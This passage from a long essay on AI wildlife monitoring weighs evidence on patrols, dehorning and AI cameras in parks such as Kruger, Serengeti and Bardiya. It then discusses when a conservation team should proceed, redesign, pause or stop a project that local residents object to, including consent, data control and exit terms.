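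The collapse in patrols is a useful test because its main cause was a shortage of money, after Tanzania closed its border with Kenya and the park lost its tourists, and not a change in poaching. The later ban on the ivory trade could explain some of the elephants' recovery, but not that of the buffalo, which people hunted for meat. Hard times may have driven more people to hunt while also cutting the park's budget, so patrols may not explain all of the recovery. Still, it seems very likely that the park would have lost many more animals without rangers, whether or not its neighbours wanted them there.

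Evidence about AI cameras is thinner. *Mitigating human–wildlife conflict and monitoring endangered tigers* describes a trial of TrailGuard AI in Dudhwa Tiger Reserve in northern India, where one camera photographed the same armed gang on two nights. In the later pictures, one of the men was carrying a dead deer. Officials quickly used the pictures to identify the men and began looking for them. The camera worked as its makers promised, but a single case isn't enough to tell whether poaching fell.

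### Rhinos with and without horns

The study of reserves in and around Kruger National Park gives a better idea of what detection achieves, because it covers many cameras over seven years. Of the measures it compared, only removing the rhinos' horns clearly reduced poaching.

Kuiper and colleagues estimate that the reserves spent at least $74 million on protecting rhinos between 2017 and 2021. The reserves kept more than 500 anti-poaching rangers in the field and installed 671 cameras of seven types. They spent about 1.2% of the money on removing horns.

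The evidence that dehorning reduces poaching is strong because seven reserves did it suddenly and at different times: two in early 2019, two in late 2019 and three in mid-2022. Poaching fell abruptly after the horns came off, and none of the other measures changed abruptly at the same time. A single outside event, such as a fall in the price of horn, is unlikely to explain the falls at all three dates.

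Kuiper and colleagues put the yearly risk of poaching at 13% for a horned rhino and 0.6% for a dehorned one. But poachers killed 111 dehorned rhinos, and even if all 2,284 that the reserves dehorned had gone without horns for the full seven years, that would be about 0.7% a year, so the 0.6% must have been averaged some other way. It also doesn't reflect what happened in Kruger National Park, where 107 of the 111 died in 2022 and 2023 and poachers killed horned and dehorned rhinos at similar rates. Horns grow back, and only about half of the park's rhinos had been dehorned in the previous 18 months.

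Dehorning may also have sent poachers elsewhere, with some evidence of a shift to Hluhluwe-iMfolozi Park. Poaching across the 11 reserves still fell overall.

The Kruger and Serengeti findings are compatible. The Serengeti records compare a park that had patrols with one that had nearly lost them, while the Kruger reserves always had hundreds of rangers and differed in how much enforcement they added. Kuiper and colleagues expect that poachers would return for the horn stumps if nobody guarded the rhinos. Some enforcement is probably necessary, but adding more may achieve little where insiders sell information and courts release offenders.

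Dehorning also avoids much of the conflict between a park and its neighbours, because it doesn't interfere with people or require photographs of herders. It doesn't protect antelopes from snares, but making poaching less rewarding has worked elsewhere. In Venezuela, poaching fell sharply when researchers moved parrot chicks to a safer place each night and returned them in the morning.

### What AI adds

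Even the Kruger study doesn't isolate the effect of AI, since it measured cameras as a group, and Dawson's reviews don't treat AI as a separate kind of project. Critics of the technology also lack evidence that isolates its effect. Parris-Piper, Dressler and colleagues (2022) warn in *Automating violence?* that camera traps and automated monitoring on the Philippine island of Palawan could lead to closer policing of Indigenous people while mines and oil palm plantations spread. They describe potential harm and explicitly don't claim to show clear causality.

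If 40 villages agreed to AI cameras and a project could afford them for only 20, it could choose the 20 by lot, then compare carcasses, arrests and women's use of the forest in both groups. This would be a fair test of the cameras' effect in villages that accept them, but it wouldn't show the effect of agreement, because a project can't assign agreement by lot. Villages that agree may already trust their rangers or have secure rights to their land, and either could improve the results.

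### Projects that began with local priorities

In West Arnhem, in northern Australia, Aboriginal rangers use camera traps to learn how their land management affects animals that matter to them. The Warddeken rangers had more pictures than they could easily sort. After long consultation about safeguards, they and their research partners tried MegaDetector, software that finds the pictures with animals in them. According to Eco News' *Rangers reimagine AI in wildlife monitoring* (2026), the software cut the pictures to check from 925,088 to 172,290 and the processing time from six months to two.

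The rangers still identify the species themselves. They used some of the time they saved to record their language, run workshops and make videos. Suzanna Nabulwad, a senior ranger, stressed the need to talk to elders about the right way to use technology. The project shortened the rangers' work and also protected their jobs, which a designer who cared only about speed might have overlooked.

This is good evidence that AI can serve a community's own aims. It is weaker evidence about projects that start with a disagreement, because the people who owned the land, ran the cameras and wanted the results were largely the same, and the cameras were for watching animals rather than catching hunters. The results also cover time saved, not whether animal numbers increased. One of the researchers works for Warddeken, which Dawson and colleagues would record as a possible conflict of interest.

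Local wishes can also change what a project sets out to measure. Near a forest reserve in Ghana, Longdon asks for residents' consent at every stage of a project that records forest sounds. She showed them that software could either track chosen species or analyse the whole soundscape, and they preferred to learn about the variety of species. A sound survey on the territory of the Gitga'at, a First Nation in western Canada, expanded into a report on all the environmental data that various organisations were collecting there, because the community's leaders needed an inventory.

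Audio recorders worry people for some of the same reasons cameras do. In *Building trust with marginalized communities in participatory acoustic monitoring through dynamic consent*, residents asked whether the devices would record their conversations. One asked what would happen if a hunter went to service a device and killed an animal on the way. Several wanted the community to run the devices itself.

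### A tiger warning that lost its backing

In the disagreements described so far, outsiders usually had money for something residents didn't want. In Nepal, a project that addressed one of the residents' own concerns ran out of support.

Nepal has a record 429 tigers, including 112 around Bardiya National Park in the south-west. Mongabay's *AI tiger-warning system rooted in local knowledge stalls for lack of support* (2026) reports 245 tiger attacks on people between 2010 and 2024, with 141 deaths. People who graze animals and collect firewood near Bardiya have long listened for the alarm calls of deer and monkeys, which often notice a tiger first.

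Researchers trained an AI model to recognise the alarm calls of chital deer, rhesus macaques and grey langurs. From December 2024 to March 2025, they ran it in the Dalla Community Forest on solar-powered recorders, which cost about $50 each, to send people automatic warnings. Thenghchu Tharu, a forest guard who monitored the pilot, thought the alerts were accurate, but the project ended before anyone could find out whether they prevented attacks.

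A hundred of these recorders would cost $5,000, less than the $7,133 that Kuiper and colleagues estimate it cost to save one rhino by dehorning. But the $5,000 excludes the staff, repairs and reliable way to reach people's phones that a working system also needs. The system would need some protection against misuse too, since poachers could use the alerts meant for villagers to find tigers.

The project may have ended because funders doubted that the system would work, or because nobody was ready to maintain it, so its end doesn't prove that they care more about tigers than about people. The pilot was too small to settle those doubts. Recorded attacks average about 16 a year. If they were spread in proportion to tiger numbers, the whole Bardiya area would average only one or two in four months, and a single community forest would probably have none, with or without a warning system. To learn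 whether the warnings save lives, someone would have to pay for several years of them across many forests.

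## Deciding whether to proceed, redesign or stop

The tiger-warning project near Bardiya ended when its support ran out, so nobody had to decide whether to continue it. A team that still has money and has heard residents object must make that decision, and it can do more than continue or stop. If a park plans to put twenty cameras on its trails, the team has six options.

| Option | What the team would do | When it fits best |
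|---|---|---|
| Proceed | Install all twenty cameras | Residents agree |
| Change the goal | Use the cameras to warn farmers about elephants | Residents care more about another problem |
| Narrow the system | Leave out the trail to the well and delete pictures of people | Residents object to one part of the plan |
| Hand over control | Let a body that residents choose run the cameras and keep the pictures | Residents distrust the operator |
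| Pause | Install nothing until a count, an inquiry or a land claim is finished | A missing fact or an unsettled right could change the answer |
| Stop | Install nothing and give up the project | Residents reject its purpose and have a right to refuse, or it would do grave harm however the team changed it |

The kind of disagreement suggests whether to proceed, redesign or stop, but other considerations can override it. The team should first find out whether anyone holds a right of consent, because that alone can settle the matter. If the land belongs to an Indigenous people and they refuse, the team should install nothing there, whether they refused because they think hunting is right or because they think cameras don't work. The team can try to answer a doubt about cameras, but it must respect the refusal even if it thinks the doubt is mistaken.

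The next question is whether outsiders can get what they want another way. If they can, there may be no need to weigh anyone's loss. Donors who want rhinos to survive could pay for dehorning, which reduced poaching around Kruger more than cameras did and doesn't require photographing people.

If there is no alternative, the team has to compare harms, including how hard each would be to undo. The team can take down a badly placed camera the next day, but it can't recall a photograph that has gone round a village or bring back the last elephants in a valley. That is a reason to limit the risk from photographs by starting with two cameras instead of twenty, and also to keep the discussions from dragging on while the elephants are at risk.

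An objection also counts for more when it comes from the people who have least. If lodge workers want the cameras and women who gather firewood don't, the team should narrow the system until those women would lose nothing basic, and stop if it can't. Sometimes the poorest person wants the project, like the widow who keeps losing goats to an armed gang. The team could then look for a smaller measure that helps her, such as an alarm at her goat pen, before it considers overriding anyone.

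### What the existing guidance leaves open

Bondi and colleagues recommend early consultation. They also suggest that researchers decide in advance what would make them withdraw, such as finding that the problem needs skills they lack. If the project goes ahead, Bondi and colleagues suggest expanding it in steps. Their model is Germany's test routes for self-driving cars, where cars gain more autonomy once they meet set criteria.

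This is good advice about timing, but it doesn't specify how large a difference in values has to be before the project should end, or how long to keep talking. The team and the village could also disagree about how long to talk, because the team may have a grant to spend and the village a harvest to bring in.

A separate question is whether a computer system is the right tool at all. Baumer and Silberman (2011), in *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)*, suggest asking whether something low-tech would work as well, whether the technology would do more harm than the situation it is meant to improve, and whether it solves a version of the problem that suits computers instead of the problem itself. They mention a proposal to map the warm and cool parts of a garden with temperature sensors, when the gardener could ask the neighbours. A park could likewise ask villagers where elephants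 leave the forest before it pays for a model to predict it.

Their question about problems that suit computers applies well to patrol software. They recall that eighteenth-century foresters calculated the largest harvest a forest could sustain without accounting for birds, fungi and dead wood, and ended up with poor soil and failed crops. A park could likewise get better at finding snares every year without learning why people set them.

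Baumer and Silberman address these questions to designers and don't discuss who should decide when residents would answer differently. A warden and a farmer could easily disagree about whether a fence would work as well as a camera. Residents could also refuse a system that passes all three tests.

Tools that can photograph people need further justification. One of the seven principles in *Principles for the socially responsible use of conservation monitoring technology and data* (Sandbrook, Clark and colleagues, 2021) is that a tool should be necessary and proportionate, two tests from human rights law. A tool is necessary only if nothing less intrusive would achieve the goal, and proportionate only if its benefits justify its effects on people. The paper also recommends that any assessment of those effects leave open the option of not proceeding.

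There is evidence that many project teams don't plan ahead. In a 2018 survey of camera-trap researchers, more than half of those with pictures of illegal activity had given them to the authorities, although most of their projects were not intended to detect people. Only 27% of participants had planned beforehand what to do in such cases.

Sandbrook and colleagues also want conservationists to seek consent from the people they may observe, but they allow exceptions for law enforcement, which includes catching poachers. They still expect enforcement to be legitimate, humane and "based on societal consent". Near a park, it matters whose consent counts, because most of a country's citizens may support a hunting ban that most people beside the park reject. Both sides could then cite this principle.

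*Principles for navigating responsible use of AI for conservation* (2026) adapts the seven principles to AI and turns them into questions for practitioners, funders and charities. Official policy is less developed. At its congress in Abu Dhabi, IUCN (2025) noted that it had no union-wide policy on AI and asked a working group to write one.

*When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy* (Barocas, Biega and colleagues, 2020) points out that an engineer or student who thinks a project should stop usually has no say, because someone more senior decides. The paper is a one-page outline for a conference session, and it raises but doesn't answer the questions of who should decide, on what values, and what happens after a moratorium. The last question matters for any team that chooses to pause. If the team can't name what would end the pause, it has either stopped without admitting it or is waiting for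 residents to get tired of objecting.

### How organisations come to abandon a system

In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) studied 40 campaigns against algorithms in fields such as policing, welfare and housing. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the systems in at least one place. The campaigns tended to go through six phases, though not always in order. People discovered the system or the harm it did, gathered evidence, publicised it and argued with the system's owner. The owner then decided what to do and, if it chose to stop, wound the system down.

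Products that people used directly, such as chatbots, were abandoned sooner than systems that organisations used on people who might not know about them. Stand-alone systems were also easier to give up than those on which other work depended. Villagers would probably find patrol software hard to get rid of, because they never see the risk map and because, once a park has organised its patrols and reports around the software, dropping it would disrupt both. Johnson and colleagues advise owners to keep a back-up plan and budget for it. A park could do this by having rangers continue to plan some patrols without the software.

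Press coverage can bring a quick result. Oregon's human services department dropped a tool for screening reports of child maltreatment two weeks after the Associated Press wrote about it. A court case in Idaho took years, and lawyers for people whose home-care benefits an algorithm had cut spent 2,000 hours on it and more than $40,000 on experts. Few villages beside a park can count on help from reporters or lawyers, so residents would do better to have the agreement give them the power to stop a project.

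Johnson and colleagues chose cases with plenty of public documents, and campaigns that fail quietly leave few, so the 24 out of 40 isn't a success rate. They also explain how campaigns succeeded, not whether they should have. A well-connected village could get rid of cameras that protect everybody, while an isolated village might fail to remove cameras that only do harm.

### Arguments for continuing after a refusal

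A team that has heard a clear refusal may think it should proceed anyway, because otherwise someone less careful will build the system. After police in Los Angeles dropped PredPol, its maker renamed itself Geolitica, advertised "data-driven community policing" and kept selling to other cities. In 2023 another policing-technology company bought some of its intellectual property. But Los Angeles did stop using PredPol, so the fact that a product survives elsewhere doesn't show that refusing it is pointless.

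The argument for building the system before a careless rival does depends on how likely the rival is to come and how much more harm it would do. Suppose a careful team's cameras would do 4 units of harm to residents and a careless rival's would do 10. If there is a 30% chance that the rival comes, the expected harm of staying away is 3, which is less than the 4 from building. Building does less harm only if the chance is above 40%. This calculation assumes that the careful team would keep the rival out, and it gives no weight to overriding the residents' refusal.

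A team that relies on this argument should be able to name the rival, show that it has money and the park's permission, and explain why residents couldn't refuse the rival too. The team should also tell the residents about the rival. If they learn that someone will install cameras anyway, they may prefer the careful team, which would then have their agreement. If they still refuse, the team could give them its risk assessment to use against the rival.

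Another argument for continuing is that the species will be gone before anyone agrees. Sandbrook and colleagues accept that a genuine crisis may justify more surveillance, but warn that declaring one is a political act, based on contested values and not always supported by science. If poachers kill 6 of a park's 60 rhinos each year, pausing for six months of talks could mean losing 3 rhinos, or 5% of the herd. If they kill 60 of 3,000 elephants each year, the same pause could mean losing 30 elephants, or 1%. These figures are upper limits, because they assume the cameras would have prevented every killing. If cameras prevented one killing in five, the delay would lead to less than one extra rhino death.

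So the argument holds when the decline is fast, the system would probably slow it, and no measure that residents accept would do the same. It fails for rhinos if the park can remove their horns while the talks continue. Where it holds, it supports a measure with an end date, not a permanent network of cameras. An Indigenous people's right to refuse doesn't disappear in an emergency, though a state that can prove the emergency has a better legal case for limiting that right. The team should also be able to show that it didn't cause the rush by consulting late.

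The team might instead reply that the state has asked for the system. That request carries weight where residents can vote and go to court, and where the hunting law treats everyone alike. It permits a university to help but doesn't oblige it to. A government can also be wrong about its own law. In one case that Johnson and colleagues collected, a Dutch court made the government stop using a system for detecting benefit fraud because the system violated the right to privacy. Where the state is a party to the dispute, as Kenya is with the Ogiek, its request shows only what one side wants.

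The state may also want the pictures. Sandbrook and colleagues advise conservationists outside government not to routinely give it data about people unless there is a legitimate prior agreement, a warrant or an imminent threat to life. Ideally, they would have agreements bar the police from using the data, but they warn that many agreements give the state ownership of it. An anti-poaching team can't promise to keep pictures from law enforcement, because its purpose is to catch offenders, but it could give the state only pictures of armed people and delete the rest. To rely on the state's request, the team would have to show that the state's authority over the land is not in dispute, that residents can challenge the project, and that officials will respect the limits on the pictures.

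### Letting a field organisation own the system

A park that may lawfully install cameras can still let someone else run them. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (Fergus, 2026) describes one such arrangement, a service called Conservation AI that Fergus's group ran at Liverpool John Moores University. Cameras in Africa emailed pictures to servers in the United Kingdom, which identified the animals and sent back alerts. Several organisations decided against the service after a first meeting, perhaps partly because the pictures would leave the country. Those that joined came to depend on a service that has since closed.

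Its replacement, Trap Tracker RT, runs on a computer that the field organisation owns. In laboratory tests it sent an alert about six seconds after a picture finished uploading. It processed 19 pictures a minute on hardware limited to roughly the computing power of a laptop. An organisation therefore wouldn't need an expensive machine, but it would need reliable electricity, backups, security and someone to install updates.

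Owning the computer doesn't guarantee control of the pictures. If the cameras send them by email, every picture passes through the email provider. The cameras can upload directly to the computer instead, which keeps the pictures on site but takes more work to set up.

Five organisations use the system, including a community forest association in Nairobi, but a field organisation is not always the community. If a park authority owns the computer, it keeps the pictures, even though residents may distrust it more than anyone else.

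Residents' control would depend partly on two lists in each project. The watch-list sets what triggers an alert, which can include people, and the other list sets who receives it. A committee that residents chose could take people off the watch-list, so that the system sent alerts only about elephants. The software would still keep every original picture, so the committee would also have to delete the pictures of people. The program's control page has no login, so residents' control would also depend on who has the key to the room.

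### Four versions of the elephant scenario

What the designers should do in the elephant-hunting case depends on why people hunt and who they are.

Suppose farmers kill elephants that raid their crops. They probably share the designers' wish for elephants to survive but put their harvest first. Catching the farmers would not stop the raids, and fines would hurt the poorest most. The team should change the goal and use its cameras to warn farmers about elephants, alongside fences or compensation. In Kenya, Project PARC has run three cameras with Trap Tracker RT since September 2026 to reduce conflict with elephants. When a camera detects an elephant, the alert opens a valve on the water supply to a shared community well.

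Fergus reports no results from the project yet. In tests on pictures of many species from unfamiliar sites, the kind of model it uses failed to find the animal in about a quarter of them. A slower model, which first detects any animal and then identifies it, missed 1.6%. If the alarm misses an elephant, a farmer who sleeps because he trusts it could lose more than one who stays up to guard his field, so a warning system should probably use the slower model. If farmers went on killing elephants after the raids stopped, they would have some other reason for it, and the decision to drop the anti-poaching goal would be wrong.

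Suppose residents hunt elephants under a customary right. They disagree with the designers about values, and they may have a right of consent even if the hunting law ignores their custom. If they refuse, the team should stop, and should not offer the park the same cameras for use on the residents' land. It could offer to help residents count elephants with equipment the residents control, so that they can set their own hunting limit. Residents who dislike the hunting could use the count too.

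Stopping the project would be wrong if a count that residents helped make showed that their hunting was wiping out the herd. The elephants and future people would have a strong claim against the hunting. After giving residents a real chance to agree among themselves to kill fewer elephants, the state could limit the hunting and ask a team to help enforce the limit.

If gangs from outside are taking ivory and residents want them stopped, the designers and residents share a goal and the project should proceed. It should begin with a few cameras on the routes the gangs use, placed away from wells and firewood paths, because residents' consent to catching gangs does not cover photographs of their neighbours. People who fear the gangs will need to give their views in private. Since cameras had no clear effect on poaching around Kruger, the team should offer a trial and not promise safety. The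 team should pause the project if the rangers who would receive the alerts have beaten people and nobody has dealt with it.

Finally, suppose residents are indifferent to elephants and want a clinic. A clinic does well on Baumer and Silberman's questions because it needs little technology and addresses the problem residents actually have. The team shouldn't respond with a health app just because it knows how to build one. But if the donor won't let the money be spent on anything except elephants, cancelling the cameras won't produce a clinic. The team can then put cameras on trails that residents never use, as long as it asks them for no unpaid help and doesn't claim that they wanted the project. It should also pass their request on to someone who funds clinics.

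The decision would change if the donor were willing to pay for either. A team that calls its work AI for social good would struggle to justify buying cameras, at least while the elephants were in no immediate danger.

### Review dates and exit terms

Residents agree to a project as it stands at the time, but both the project and their circumstances can change. Sandbrook and colleagues want consent to be ongoing, and Bondi and colleagues suggest regular checkpoints that everyone has agreed on. Neither group specifies what should happen if nobody meets at a checkpoint.

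The safest rule is to switch the cameras off unless residents renew the agreement. If the project instead continues until someone objects, residents have to organise every year to keep a power they already had, and the team has little reason to arrange a meeting. The drawback is that a useful system could lapse because a flood or an election delayed the renewal. A one-month grace period would cover most such cases.

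For the village with twenty cameras, the partners could agree on one year, with a review after ten months. They should hold the review earlier if the park wants to share the pictures with the police or closes a trail to herders, if a ranger misuses a picture, if new software can recognise faces, or if a payment for ruined crops is missed. Sandbrook and colleagues call the gradual spread of a tool to new purposes "surveillance creep", and want conservationists to test each new purpose as strictly as the original one. The partners can also have reason for a review if gangs stop killing elephants, because the cameras may then no longer be proportionate.

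The partners also need to decide what happens when the project ends. The park should delete the pictures, including copies in mailboxes and on partners' servers, except any that a court needs. If the park has used the pictures to train a model, the partners also have to decide whether to keep the model.

Past decisions are easier to forget. Johnson and colleagues found that most owners who abandoned a system did not reconsider the decisions it had influenced. British exam boards were an exception. After protests, they replaced the grades an algorithm had assigned with grades based on teachers' assessments. If a park drops its cameras because the software was unreliable, it should review any fine that depended on them. Patrol software can also influence later models, which may learn from what rangers recorded on the routes it selected.

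If residents want to keep some of the cameras to watch their fields, the team should hand over the passwords and some money for repairs. It should take down any others, since people who pass a camera can't tell whether it is working.

Leaving can also harm the team's partners. Xu and colleagues report that, in many of the projects at their workshop, the AI model was only about 10% of the work of fitting AI into a park's management. A team that delivers a model and goes home therefore leaves most of the work to others. If the team leaves before the model works, a charity may have spent months preparing data for nothing, so Xu and colleagues suggest asking whether the charity could use that data even without AI. Scouts may also lose their pay, and farmers may lose their warnings. The partners should set aside money for the exit at the start, because many projects end when their funding runs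 out.
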